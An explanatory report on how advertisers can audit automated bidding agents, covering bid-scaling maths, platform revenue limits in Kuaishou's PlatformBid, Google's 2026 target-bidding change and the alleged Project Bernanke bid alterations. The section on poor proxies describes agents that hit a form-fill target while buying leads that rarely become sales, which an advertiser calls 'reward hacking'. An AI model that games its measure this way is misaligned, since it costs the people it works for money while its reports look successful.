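# Auditing automated bidding agents: how advertisers can check what the software buying for them optimises

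## How bidding agents work and what an audit has to establish

A bidding agent, or autobidder, is software that buys advertising space for an advertiser, here called the principal. The principal enters a budget and a goal, and the agent turns them into a separate bid for each chance to show an ad. Advertisers used to set bids by hand, often one for each group of search keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the main products that replaced this. The oldest gets as many clicks as it can for a daily budget. Target CPA gets as many conversions (customer actions the principal wants, such as sales or sign-ups) as it can while holding the average cost per conversion to a set figure. Target ROAS does the same with a set average revenue per dollar of ad spend. Auditing a bidding agent means checking whether its purchases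 served the goal the principal entered.

A lot of money is spent this way. IAB's *Internet Ad Revenue Report* (2026), which PwC compiles for the US online advertising trade body, puts "programmatic" (machine-based) ad revenue in the United States at $162.4 billion in 2025, against $18.0 billion for other placements. Programmatic revenue was therefore 90% of the combined total, which excludes search advertising. The programmatic category also includes some deals that bidding agents don't price, because the two sides agreed the price in advance. For search, more than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding*, but that is a share of advertisers, not dollars. Meta's Advantage+ suite, which automates the choice of audience, placement and budget, reached a rate of $75 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according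 to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026). That is a bit under a third of Meta's ad revenue at that quarter's pace. None of these figures is exactly the share of spending whose bids an agent chooses, but that share is unlikely to be small.

### One auction, from page load to report

When someone opens a news site with ad space at the top of the page, the site's ad server, the software that manages the sale and display of its ads, sends out an ad request. An ad exchange then runs an auction while the page loads. Google's *Ad Tech One Sheets* describe a version in which the exchange requests bids simultaneously from Google's own buying tools, outside demand-side platforms (DSPs, services that bid for advertisers across many sellers of ad space), and other exchanges, which first run their own auctions and then forward their best bids. The highest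 bid net of fees wins, the ad server shows the winning ad, and Google pays the publisher after taking its share of the revenue.

Three bids are enough to show how the price depends on the rules. Say the bidders offer $5, $4 and $2 for a thousand views. In a first-price auction the $5 bidder wins and pays $5. In a second-price auction the same bidder wins and pays $4, or a cent more, just enough to beat the next bid. (A reserve price, the seller's floor, of $4.50 would lift that payment to $4.50, and a bidder who didn't know about the floor could mistake it for a rival.)

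The rules also change what a sensible bidder does. If the views are worth exactly $5 to the top bidder and it cares about profit, it can bid $5 in the second-price auction. Bidding less would risk losing without lowering the price, and bidding more would risk paying above $5. Economists call such an auction incentive compatible because a participant does best by reporting its true value. In the first-price auction, winning with a $5 bid earns no profit. The bidder would do better to offer $4.01, but it would have to know about the competing $4 bid. So first-price bidding depends heavily on guessing what others will bid. Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and promised buyers there some help with the guessing. After each auction closes, it sends them the lowest bid that would have won. The buyer is typically a DSP, so the advertiser depends on the DSP to pass this number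 on.

Advertisers ordinarily get a report of the total views, clicks, spend and conversions for a campaign. A purchase counts as a conversion if tracking software records it and a rule connects it to an earlier ad. Under the rule for video ads in Google's *About Smart Bidding*, an ad gets credit for a website purchase if the viewer watched ten seconds of the ad and bought within three days, even if they would have bought anyway.

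The route above is open programmatic buying. At least in principle, different companies run the DSP, the exchange and the publisher's software, and an auditor can compare one company's records with another's. On a closed-loop platform, a single company owns the ad space, the auction, the bidding agent and the reporting. Examples include buying search ads through Google's Smart Bidding and buying Facebook or Instagram ads through Advantage+. The two arrangements overlap, because Google also runs a DSP, an exchange and an ad server for the open web. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a US federal court found Google liable for monopolising the markets for the exchange and the ad server. IAB puts the ten largest companies' share of US internet ad revenue at 84.1% and attributes it partly to their "end-to-end buying environments".

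### What the agent computes

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) splits a bidding agent's work into three tasks. The agent predicts what each ad opportunity is worth, for example the probability that a click will lead to a purchase. It forecasts how many opportunities will come up and what they will cost. Then it chooses bids. The paper's running example is an advertiser who wants as many purchases as possible at an average of no more than $2 each.

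An outsider can't easily redo the first task. Smart Bidding's predictions draw on the device, the location, the hour, the wording of the search, the person's earlier visits to the advertiser's site and a good deal else, including combinations of signals that Google makes available only to its own agent. The third task, though, has a standard form that anyone can write down. Let $v_j$ be the predicted number of conversions from opportunity $j$ (usually a small fraction), let $x_j$ be 1 if the agent wins it and 0 otherwise, and let $p_j$ be what the agent pays, which is zero if it loses. With a budget $B$ and a target cost per conversion $T$, the problem is

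$$\max \sum_j v_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j p_j \le T \sum_j v_j x_j .$$

The bidding agent has to get as many conversions as it can without exceeding the budget or letting the average cost per conversion rise above the target. A return target works the same way, with revenue in place of conversions. Both limits apply to totals, not to the price of any single ad purchase.

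The usual solution is uniform bid scaling. The agent converts each prediction into dollars at the target rate and multiplies every one of them by the same number $m$:

$$b_j = m \cdot T v_j .$$

With a target of $2 per purchase, a click with a 3% chance of leading to a purchase is worth 6 cents, and one with a 10% chance is worth 20 cents. At a multiplier of 1.2, the agent bids 7.2 cents and 24 cents. In a second-price auction, this wins every click that costs less than $2.40 per expected purchase. The average can still meet the $2 target because many of those clicks will cost much less. As in a knapsack problem, the agent takes the cheapest expected purchases first and continues until it reaches a limit. When each opportunity is tiny relative to the whole campaign, no other way of bidding does better.

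Aggarwal and colleagues derive the best multiplier by linear programming. In the notation above it satisfies

$$m T = \frac{1 + T\alpha_T}{\alpha_T + \alpha_B},$$

where $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_B$ are the extra conversions that one more dollar of room under the target or the budget would buy. If only the target binds, $m$ comes out above one. A tight budget pushes it down, possibly well below one.

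The agent doesn't have these quantities in advance, so it adjusts the multiplier using feedback. If conversions have cost $1.80 on average against a $2 target, the agent has slack and raises the multiplier to win more. If they have cost $2.15, it lowers the multiplier. In the simplest version, which Paes Leme and colleagues analyse, the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack. As long as the multiplier stays within fixed bounds, the average breach of the target shrinks towards zero over time. A single expensive afternoon is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong.

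Erratic bidding is also weak evidence. The same paper proves that two such agents competing with each other always settle down, but constructs a market in which three cycle indefinitely. The proofs assume perfect predictions and conditions that never change, and real markets are presumably messier. In first-price auctions, the best bid is generally not a fixed multiple of the value, so an auditor has to know the auction format before expecting a straight line between value and bid.

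The agent described so far maximises value, meaning it gets as many conversions as possible within the limits. An agent that maximises profit would instead maximise value minus cost, which can lead it to buy different ad slots. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, two slots are together worth 8 and cost 7, and a third is worth 7 and costs 8. A profit maximiser buys the first two and keeps a surplus of 1. A value maximiser whose only constraint is that total cost must not exceed total value buys all three, worth 15 at a cost of 15, leaving no surplus. To win the third slot it has to bid more than 8 for something worth 7 (a multiplier of 7/6 is enough), so bidding true value is not optimal for a value maximiser, even in a second-price auction. Aggarwal and colleagues put both goals into one formula, value minus $\lambda$ times cost, with $\lambda = 0$ for the value maximiser and $\lambda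 = 1$ for the profit maximiser.

An advertiser can easily ask for profit maximisation and get value maximisation instead. Google's table of bidding strategies lists Target ROAS under the business goal "Increase profit", but describes the strategy as getting as many conversions as possible at a fixed budget or return, which is value maximisation. An advertiser therefore can't call it a malfunction when such an agent buys its last few sales at a loss.

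Newer agents learn how to set the multiplier through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Here the action is a bid or a multiplier, and the reward is clicks or conversions, sometimes with a penalty for breaking a limit. In *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026) keep an ordinary budget controller and train a small neural network to adjust, once an hour and within fixed bounds, how strongly the controller reacts. The network's inputs are eight numbers, such as the remaining budget and the previous bid. Training simulates the same campaign 16 times and adjusts the network towards the runs that collected more clicks than the group's average.

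Generative agents treat a campaign as a sequence to complete, much as a language model treats text. *TUGB* (2026) distinguishes two lines of work. Diffusion models produce a whole path of campaign states and bids by gradually removing noise from a random one. Decision transformers predict the next action from the previous ones and a target total return. Researchers train these agents mostly on logs of past auctions because trial and error with live budgets is too risky, as *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) also argues. Even so, *SEGB* (2026) reports A/B tests on a live advertising platform, and Safin and colleagues mention a generative system at the Chinese company Meituan that trims bids to avoid overpaying and serves billions of bid requests a day. These agents are harder to audit because their goal is set by the reward that developers chose for training, and no short rule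 connects the slack in the target to the next bid.

### What the principal has to check

Anyone who delegates a decision to a party with other interests, and can't fully observe what that party does, has what economists call a principal-agent problem. AdExchanger's opinion column *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem* argues against closed-loop platforms on the grounds that Google built the marketplace, the bidder and the measurement, and earns more when advertisers spend more. That gives Google a motive to increase spending, but it isn't evidence of misconduct. A platform also loses money if advertisers get poor results and leave, but this only deters it if advertisers can tell that their results are poor. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, expects that by 2028 more than 70% of the world's ad spending will go through self-serve platforms where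 AI materially influences buying and cost. It advises marketing chiefs to get evidence of their returns from a source other than the platform.

Incentive compatibility also matters for the target the advertiser enters. If an advertiser that breaks even at $2 per sale honestly enters $2, a value-maximising agent is allowed to keep buying until the average sale costs $2, which leaves no profit. The advertiser would do better to enter a lower target. The target in the account may therefore be strategic, so an auditor should ask what the advertiser wanted as well as what it entered.

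Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that cost and return targets became popular partly because advertisers can verify them. Advertisers can see both spend and conversions, and dividing spend by conversions gives the average cost. To check a profit-maximising agent, they would need to know the prices in auctions they never saw. This explanation seems right (though Paes Leme and colleagues work at Google, as do the survey's authors), but the calculation only shows whether the agent met the target. An agent that found half the conversions available at $2 would pass, as would one that found them all. The check also relies on the reported conversions being accurate.

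A full audit therefore has six questions to answer:

1. Is the working objective, meaning what the algorithm in fact maximises, the same as the stated one? The owner may have built in further limits, for instance to protect the platform's revenue.

2. Did the agent keep to the budget and the target? Before doing the arithmetic, the auditor has to establish the period and the tolerance. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* describes budgets that run for anything from a few days to a few weeks, and a setting for how far the agent may depart from a return target.

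3. Was the result close to the best available? The standard measure is regret, the gap between what the agent achieved and what the best fixed alternative would have achieved. For second-price auctions under stable conditions, Aggarwal and colleagues cite an algorithm whose total regret grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so the loss per auction dwindles. A large gap that persists would need explaining, but measuring it takes data on the auctions the agent lost.

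4. Did the auction charge the price that its announced rules imply?

5. Were the views real, and did the ads appear in acceptable places? Bots can produce views, clicks and even conversions (the trade calls all of this invalid traffic), and an agent that learns from fake conversions will bid more for the traffic that produces them. Keeping ads away from content the advertiser has ruled out goes by the name of brand safety.

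6. Did the ads cause the sales? An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. Among the signals in Google's own list is whether a shopper put something in a cart last week, since such a person is likelier to buy soon. Bidding high for that shopper is a good way to hit a target CPA. The agent would have followed its instructions exactly, at a fair price and with a real person on the other end, and the advertiser might still have paid for a sale it was about to get for free.

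## How an agent's working objective can differ from the stated one

In the textbook problem, an agent maximises the advertiser's chosen conversions within the advertiser's budget and cost target. A real agent can depart from this because its owner adds goals, changes what a setting means, or alters a bid after the agent has computed it. Even without these changes, the agent can produce poor results for the advertiser if the number it maximises is a bad measure of what the advertiser wanted.

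### The owner's goals enter the optimisation

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a closed-loop platform. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PlatformBid*, argue that agents on such a platform should raise the platform's total revenue as well as advertisers' conversions. (The team comes from Kuaishou and two universities.) Their version of the bidding problem keeps the advertiser's goal, budget and cost target and adds limits of the platform's own:

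$$\sum_j e_{jl} \le O_l \ \text{ for each } l .$$

Here $e_{jl}$ is the effect of opportunity $j$ on the platform's metric $l$, and $O_l$ is a threshold that the platform picks. In the paper's example, the platform's total revenue must not fall below what a baseline bidding strategy would have earned. (Revenue then enters with a minus sign, because the condition has the form of an upper limit.)

The revenue condition rules out some changes that advertisers would like. A new algorithm that bought every advertiser the same conversions for 5% less money would fail it, unless the agents spent the savings on more ads.

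An auditor who read the agent's code might not find the condition there. In the paper's standard bid formula, the bid depends only on the predicted value of the opportunity and on the advertiser's own limits, and the reward for training the agents is conversions. The platform's interest comes in one level up, when the platform compares candidate algorithms and decides which one to deploy. PlatformBid is a benchmark for that comparison. It simulates 48 advertisers in a second-price auction under three kinds of competition:

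- All 48 use the same algorithm, as they would after a platform-wide launch.
- Half use the candidate and half a reference algorithm, as in a partial rollout. The platform can then see whether the candidate's gains come at other advertisers' expense.
- All use the same algorithm, but seven of them have double budgets, as some advertisers might around Black Friday.

Some of the scoring also favours the platform's interest. The benchmark scores agents higher for spending a larger share of the budget, so an agent that achieved the same result for less money would score worse on that measure. But it also penalises agents that exceed the advertiser's cost target.

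In some simulations, agents of similar design all bid low, which made ads cheap for the advertisers using them. Yang and colleagues regard this as collusion that harms the platform's revenue, and they set a reserve price at 80% of the historical market price to prevent it. With that floor, in the partial rollout with rare conversions, a variant of the decision transformer won 44.4 conversions per advertiser at 63% of the target cost, while the team's own agent, BidFlow, won 38.1 at 83%. When they raised the floor to 85%, BidFlow led on the benchmark's combined score, by 32.0 to 25.8. A seller has legitimate reasons to set a floor, but raising this one changed which agent looked best, and an advertiser might well have preferred the decision transformer variant.

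Yang and colleagues also tested BidFlow for 13 days on Kuaishou's live-streaming ads against the agent then in use, giving each a third of the traffic. BidFlow increased ad views by 0.27%, cost by 0.30% and "target cost" by 0.68%. Cost is what advertisers paid, so it is also the platform's revenue. The paper uses target cost as a measure of conversions but doesn't define it. It most likely counts each conversion at the advertiser's target price. If so, the value of conversions at those prices rose by 0.68% while advertisers' spending rose by 0.30%, so they paid about 0.4% less for the same value.

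The platform and advertisers both gained a little on average, although the paper gives no margin of error for effects this small. Including platform goals in the optimisation is not by itself evidence that advertisers lose. But under the revenue condition, Kuaishou would have rejected an agent that raised conversions by 0.68% and cut revenue by 1%.

The owner can also choose among outcomes that are all defensible. Competing agents can settle into more than one Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which no agent could do better by changing only its own bids. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Alibaba and Yale, presents a method for picking the equilibrium that best serves a platform-wide aim. In its example, three advertisers compete for ten ad views, and there are two equilibria. Every advertiser spends its whole budget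 in both, but the total value to advertisers is 5.2% higher in one. Moving to the higher-value one raises the first advertiser's bid multiplier from 0.66 to 1.02 and cuts the second's from 1.29 to 0.86.

The platform in this case aims for the highest total value to all advertisers. Although this goal is benign, a higher total doesn't guarantee that each advertiser gets more. An advertiser that checked its own agent in either equilibrium would find it bidding as well as it could against the others. The important choice was between the two equilibria, and no single advertiser's records would show it.

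### The meaning of a target changes

On 17 August 2026 Google changed how its agent treats a target in campaigns limited by their budget. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 that has been getting conversions for $5. After the change, its average cost per conversion moves towards $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. The change covers search, shopping and several other campaign types. Display and hotel campaigns already worked this way, so the same setting had meant different things across campaign types.

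There was nothing wrong with the old gap between $10 and $5. Vallaeys, in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, explains it with the bid formula from the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues. (Vallaeys runs Optmyzr, which sells software for supervising Google's automation.) If a campaign exhausts its budget while comfortably beating its target, more room under the target would buy nothing. So $\alpha_T = 0$, and the bid per expected conversion becomes

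$$mT = \frac{1}{\alpha_B}.$$

Only the budget limits what the agent buys, so the target no longer affects its bids. If one more dollar of budget would buy an eighth of a conversion, the agent bids $8 per expected conversion, and it would bid the same with a target of $20. It spends the budget on the cheapest conversions it can find.

If the campaign in Google's example had a $1,000 budget, it would get 200 conversions at $5 each, or 100 at $10 each if it still spent the full budget. An agent that maximised conversions subject to a $10 ceiling would stay at $5, which is within the ceiling and yields twice as many conversions. The target now works as a set point, a value the agent moves towards from above or below. In AdExchanger's column on the change, Toni Poulain of the agency Goodway Group describes the entered target as a price the advertiser has said it is willing to pay.

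Google has published the intended result but not the mechanism. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Making Broader Smart Bidding Updates?* (2026) quotes Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, as saying that a campaign with a target will now bid the same way whether or not its budget is limited. One simple reading is that the target alone sets the bids, and the budget only limits how many auctions the campaign can afford to enter.

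Suppose 400 conversions are available, 200 at an average of $5 and 200 at an average of $15. With no budget limit and a $10 target, the agent buys all 400 for $4,000. With a $1,000 budget, the old agent bought the 200 cheaper ones. On this reading, the new agent bids as if it had $4,000 and spends its $1,000 on a representative quarter of the market, which is 100 conversions at an average of $10.

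Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says the change "will not directly result in increased spend" and that budget limits still hold. This is true but not very informative for a campaign that already spent its whole budget. Neither of Google's two help pages uses the $10 example to show what happens to the number of conversions. The closest they come is saying that switching to another strategy, Maximize Conversions, can help maintain conversion volume. Google also advises advertisers to keep budgets comfortably above average spend. An advertiser that wants its 200 conversions back at the $10 target would need $2,000, so the change could still increase spend indirectly.

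Google says it made the change to make campaigns more predictable. In the example above, an advertiser who quadrupled the budget under the old behaviour would have seen the average cost rise from $5 to $10. Now the average is $10 at either budget. That makes planning easier, but only because the advertiser pays the higher average from the start. Part of what Google calls fluctuation was diminishing returns, since the cheapest conversions run out first.

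The change is easier to justify if the old agent overshot its target. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* relays an example from Aaron Levy, a search advertising specialist, in which a campaign with a $12 target averages $8 but might jump to $16 if its budget doubled. The agent would then be missing the target, and tying bids to the target at every budget could plausibly fix that. In the same article, Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), a company that manages Google Ads for retailers, argues that the old agent was too conservative because it kept to the safest auctions and rarely tried others. He may be right about learning, since an agent that buys only in familiar auctions will miss opportunities, but his argument doesn't show that an advertiser with a fixed $1,000 would have been better off with less efficient purchases.

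Some advertisers had deliberately relied on the old behaviour. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Ending Target Overperformance* quotes Joey Bidner, who ran several of his best accounts with loose targets. The budget kept spending down, and the loose target left the agent free to look for bargains.

These advertisers can get some of this back. In the example, entering $5 as the target recovers the 200 cheap conversions for $1,000, as long as prices don't change. If prices fall so that $1,000 could buy 250 conversions at $4, the $5 target may keep the campaign at 200. If prices rise, the campaign may not spend its budget. Maximize Conversions would adjust to changing prices, but it has no target to protect the advertiser when they rise.

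PPC Land (2026) reports that Google announced the change on 15 June, nine weeks before it took effect, and from 6 July offered a tool that compares each affected campaign's target with its recent results and lets the advertiser update the target. Google didn't alter any targets itself, which respected advertisers' settings but meant that those who did nothing got the new behaviour. The tool recommends no target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so the smallest advertisers had to work out their own.

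Google's update to target-based bidding finished rolling out on 27 August, according to its help page (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*). The best data so far on its effects come from smec. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median budget-limited campaign in smec's data went from about 20% above its return target to roughly matching it within three weeks. On the same spending, that is about 17% less revenue, a substantial loss but much smaller than the halving in Google's own example. At one British homeware retailer, the average price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week.

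Higher click prices suggest that the agent raised its bids, one of four mechanisms Vallaeys proposed before the change. The others were entering different auctions, pacing the budget differently, and moving money between channels such as search and video. All four could be happening at once. *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Ryan's charts of median click prices, which show budget-limited campaigns and the rest diverging after August. Ryan attributes this to budget-limited campaigns giving up a pool of cheap clicks that other campaigns can now buy.

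Google left campaigns without a budget limit alone, which makes them a natural comparison group, but they compete in the same auctions as campaigns with one and may have got cheaper clicks because of the change. If so, the gap between the two groups overstates the harm to the budget-limited campaigns. The smec team also thinks that some unaffected rivals raised their return targets needlessly, which makes the comparison less reliable. smec's data cover only campaigns it has access to, and there is no response from Google. I wouldn't read the 20% as an estimate for all advertisers.

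None of the published data measure whether Google itself gains. A campaign that still spends its whole budget pays Google the same as before but buys fewer clicks. Google can sell the remaining clicks to advertisers with unspent budget, so its total revenue could rise even though capped campaigns spend no more.

### The owner alters the bids

In both of these cases, the agent's bid still enters the auction unchanged. The best-known case in which bids were allegedly changed beforehand is Project Bernanke, a Google programme that began in 2013. The details come from an antitrust suit that Texas and other states brought against Google.

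Google acknowledged in court documents that Project Bernanke existed, according to Engadget's *Google allegedly gave its ad system an advantage with a special project*. An internal presentation from 2013 said the programme was expected to bring in $230 million that year. Fox Business' *Google's secret 'Project Bernanke' revealed in Texas antitrust case* reports, citing the court documents, that the programme used data on past bids and that Google didn't tell publishers about it.

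The states' account of how it worked is an allegation. Carrier Management (2021) and AdExchanger's report on the unsealed complaint describe a later version, from about 2015, which ran roughly like this:

1. Google Ads, the buying tool, collected its advertisers' bids for an ad view on Google's exchange.
2. It dropped the second-highest bid from the publisher's auction, which lowered the price at which the auction closed.
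3. It paid the publisher on the basis of the lower bid and charged the advertiser on the basis of a higher one.
4. It kept the difference or put it into a pool.
5. It used the pool to raise the bids of Google Ads customers in other auctions that they would probably have lost.

Suppose two Google Ads customers bid $10 and $8, and an outside buyer bids $5. In an honest second-price auction, the winner pays $8 and the publisher receives $8, ignoring fees. If Google Ads withholds the $8 bid, the auction closes at $5. Google Ads still charges the winner $8, pays the publisher $5 and puts $3 in the pool. In the next auction, a Google Ads customer bids $6 against an outside bid of $7. Google Ads raises the $6 bid above $7, wins at a price of $7, charges the customer $6 and takes the other $1 from the pool.

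The first publisher lost $3. The second gained $1, because the outside buyer would otherwise have won at $6, and that buyer lost the view. The first advertiser paid $8, the same as it would have paid with every bid in the auction, but $3 more than the price at which the auction closed. Whether it lost anything depends on which of those prices is used for comparison. The second advertiser got a view that its own bid couldn't have won. So publishers and rival buyers have the most obvious complaint, and Google's advertisers may have gained or lost depending on how much of the pool Google spent on their behalf.

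Google disputes the states' account, saying that the suit mischaracterised an improvement to how it optimises advertisers' bids and that its data were comparable to what other buying tools had. It also pointed to a British regulator's finding that it had no such advantage. In a later complaint, the states also accused Google of misrepresenting the type of auction it was running. Techdirt's *States' 3rd Amended Antitrust Complaint Against Google Looks A Lot More Damning* (2022) considered this close to fraud if true.

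The federal ruling of April 2025 came in a separate case, brought by the Justice Department and another group of states. Besides the two monopolies, the court found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server to its exchange. But according to the encyclopaedia article *United States v. Google LLC (2023)*, it also held that the plaintiffs had failed to prove a distinct market for advertiser ad networks, which are on the buying side, where Bernanke allegedly altered the bids. None of these holdings establishes that Bernanke deceived advertisers or publishers.

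After the liability ruling, the plaintiffs proposed a judgment that would require Google to sell parts of the business. In its brief after the remedies trial, Google opposed a sale, arguing that it could disrupt a system that handles 55 million bid requests a second. Google described the plaintiffs' main reason for wanting a sale as a lack of trust in the company. The dispute involves a choice familiar to auditors, between checking an agent's owner and removing the owner's conflict of interest.

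### The agent maximises a poor proxy

An agent can also follow its instructions perfectly and buy the wrong things. Many companies can't easily report a sale to the ad platform because it happens weeks later over the phone, so they report a filled-in web form instead. Search Engine Journal's *Your Google Ads Account Is Hitting Its Targets* describes how the agent then tends to become very good at finding people who fill in forms, whether or not they ever buy.

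Suppose forms from one group of searchers cost $20 each and one in twenty leads to a sale, so each sale costs $400. Forms from another group cost $40 each, but one in four leads to a sale, so each sale costs $160. An agent that optimises for the number of forms will favour the first group, and its report will look excellent because $20 per form is below the target CPA of $30.

Revenue is a better measure than forms, but it has a similar problem. The same article compares a return of 4.0 on products with a 20% margin and on products with a 60% margin. Each dollar of advertising brings in $4 of sales in both cases. On the first product that leaves 80 cents of margin, so the advertiser loses 20 cents. On the second it leaves $2.40, a gain of $1.40. The break-even return is one divided by the margin, which is 5.0 for the first product and about 1.7 for the second. A single return target across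 both will be wrong for at least one of them. (The sales an agent gets credit for may also be sales that would have happened anyway, which no choice of margin or form will reveal.)

In November 2026 the advertiser David Melamed publicly asked whether Google's bidding has a "reward hacking" problem, AI researchers' term for when a system scores well on its assigned measure in ways its designers didn't want. His remedy was to send Google a different value for each conversion, based on the advertiser's own estimate of its worth. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Encourages Dynamically Scoring Conversion Values*, Marvin replies that the system is meant to work this way, and that advertisers should send data such as profit margins and predicted customer value.

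Marvin's answer is sound but incomplete. With values attached, the agent in the forms example would count a form from the first group as 0.05 sales and one from the second as 0.25, and it would switch to the second group. But the advertiser needs enough completed sales to estimate those values, and a firm that closes three deals a month has too few. The estimates also become part of the working objective. If the advertiser's model overestimates the value of a certain kind of lead, the agent will buy more of them, so an audit has to cover that model as well as the platform's.

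Google's August change also makes a carelessly set target riskier. An outdated, overly generous target used to be safe in a budget-limited campaign because it had no effect on bids, but the agent now bids to meet it.

### Which divergences are breaches

The stated objective includes what the owner told the advertiser about how the agent works, so a divergence that contradicts those statements is a breach. A harmful divergence may not be a breach if it contradicts none of them.

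| Divergence | Breach? | What the advertiser could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Platform goals in the optimisation | Only if the owner told advertisers that the agent serves their goals alone. Publishing a research paper is not the same as telling customers. | Very little. The advertiser never sees the algorithm that the platform rejected. |
| New meaning for a target | No, in Google's case, because Google announced the change and its expected effect. | A good deal. Average cost moves towards the target, and click prices may rise. |
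| Altered bids, as the states allege of Bernanke | Towards publishers, yes, if the states are right about the auction type. Towards advertisers, it depends on what Google told them about bids and charges. | Almost nothing from campaign reports. The advertiser would need the bid that entered the auction, the closing price and the publisher's receipt. |
| Poor proxy | No. The agent does what the advertiser entered. | Most of it, by matching reported conversions to its own sales and margins. |

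Disclosure also affects what an advertiser can notice. The homeware retailer whose clicks went from 17p to 27p could check the rise against a public announcement and a date. If Google had made the same change without announcing it, the retailer could easily have blamed a new competitor or early Christmas shopping, and a campaign that had slipped from well above its return target to just meeting it would still have looked on target.

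## What spend and conversion totals can show about an agent

Advertisers can use spend and conversion totals to check whether an agent met a cost or return target, which Paes Leme and colleagues offer as one reason targets are popular. The totals don't show whether the agent maximised profit. If an advertiser spends $1,200 on 120 conversions worth $10 each, it can see that its profit was zero, but not whether a better agent could have earned more. To work that out, it would need to know how each possible bid would have changed its chance of winning and the price, for every ad opportunity.

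Paes Leme and colleagues say there is no consensus on why targets are so widespread, and they give two other explanations. One is that advertisers spread money over several channels, such as search, television and print, and shift it towards whichever has the higher return. In theory they should compare the cost of the last, most expensive conversion in each channel, but that figure is very noisy because it depends on a single purchase, and it isn't available for television. The other is that companies judge their marketing departments by overall return. Either would make targets popular even if advertisers never used them for checking, so their popularity is only weak evidence that advertisers do.

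### A target as protection against the seller

Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, give a reason why an advertiser that cares only about profit might choose target CPA. They compare it with marginal CPA, where the advertiser names the most it will pay for any single conversion and the agent bids that amount everywhere. The two formats can produce the same purchases if the seller follows its announced second-price rules, but they differ if the seller can raise its reserve prices after seeing the bids.

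The model is a game with four steps. The seller announces a reserve price, the advertiser picks a format and enters a number, the seller may change the reserve, and then the auctions run.

Suppose a conversion is worth $10 to an advertiser, and the prices of available conversions are spread evenly from zero upwards, with ten conversions in each one-dollar range. With an honest seller, a marginal bid of $10 buys 100 conversions at an average of $5, for a profit of $500. A dishonest seller sees the $10 bid and raises the reserve to $10, so the advertiser pays $10 for each conversion and makes no profit. An advertiser that expects this does best by lowering its bid to $5, which buys 50 conversions at $5 each, for a profit of $250.

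If the advertiser now enters $5 as a target, the agent can pay up to $10 for a conversion as long as the average stays at $5. It buys all 100 for $500, and the profit is back to $500. If the seller adds a reserve of $3, the cheapest conversions cost more, so the agent can buy fewer expensive ones before the average reaches $5. It stops at conversions costing $9 and buys 90 for $450, so the seller loses $50 by adding the reserve. The seller collects an average of $5 per conversion either way, so it earns most by selling as many as possible, which also suits the advertiser.

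Mehta and Perlroth prove that with a single bidder, the advertiser always earns more with a target than with a marginal bid if the seller can't commit to its rules. The seller usually earns more too, although the paper constructs a market where it earns less. In the example, the seller's revenue doubles from $250 to $500. With rival bidders, the advertiser still does better with a target as long as the rivals never bid above their own values and the seller can set a separate reserve for each advertiser and opportunity. The advertiser's choice depends on what it believes about the seller, so even an honest seller may gain by offering targets to customers who distrust it.

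The assumptions limit what this means for an audit. The game happens once, and Mehta and Perlroth note that repeated dealings, transparent reports and outside audits could give advertisers confidence in marginal bids as well. More importantly, the seller in the model can cheat only through the auction. It still respects the target and counts conversions correctly, and the agent still buys as many conversions as the target allows. On a closed-loop platform, the company that might raise the reserve also runs the agent and counts the conversions. A target protects the advertiser from one kind of manipulation if the seller doesn't use the others. (Both researchers work at Google, which sells target bidding.)

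### The same average from different purchases

Suppose 60 conversions are available at each of four prices, $4, $8, $12 and $16. The target is $10, and a conversion is also worth $10 to the advertiser.

| Groups the agent buys | Conversions | Spend | Average cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 240 | $2,400 | $10 | $0 |
| $8 and $12 | 120 | $1,200 | $10 | $0 |
| $4 and $16 | 120 | $1,200 | $10 | $0 |
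| $4, $8 and $12 | 180 | $1,440 | $8 | $360 |
| $4 and $8 | 120 | $720 | $6 | $480 |

Every row meets the target. The second and third rows have identical totals, although the agent bought completely different things in each case. An agent that maximises conversions should produce the first row, but an advertiser that got the second wouldn't know that another 120 conversions were available within its target.

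Setting a budget doesn't solve the problem. With $1,200, the best agent would buy the $4 and $8 groups and 40 of the $12 conversions, for a total of 160 at an average of $7.50. An agent that bought the $8 and $12 groups would deliver 40 fewer conversions, but it might look better because it spent the whole budget and hit the target exactly. This check also misses Google's August 2026 change to target bidding, for the same reason.

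For an advertiser that wants profit, the last row is best, because the agent buys every conversion that costs less than it is worth and no others. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) notes that this requires a limit on the cost of each further purchase, whereas return targets limit only the average. Maximising return wouldn't maximise profit either, since the advertiser would buy only the single cheapest click. *GSP* (2017) notes that a return limit can also leave profitable ads unbought. With a target of $5 in the example, the agent would buy the $4 group and only 20 of the $8 conversions, passing up 40 that would each have earned $2. The right target is $6, but the advertiser can't work that out without knowing what is for sale at each price.

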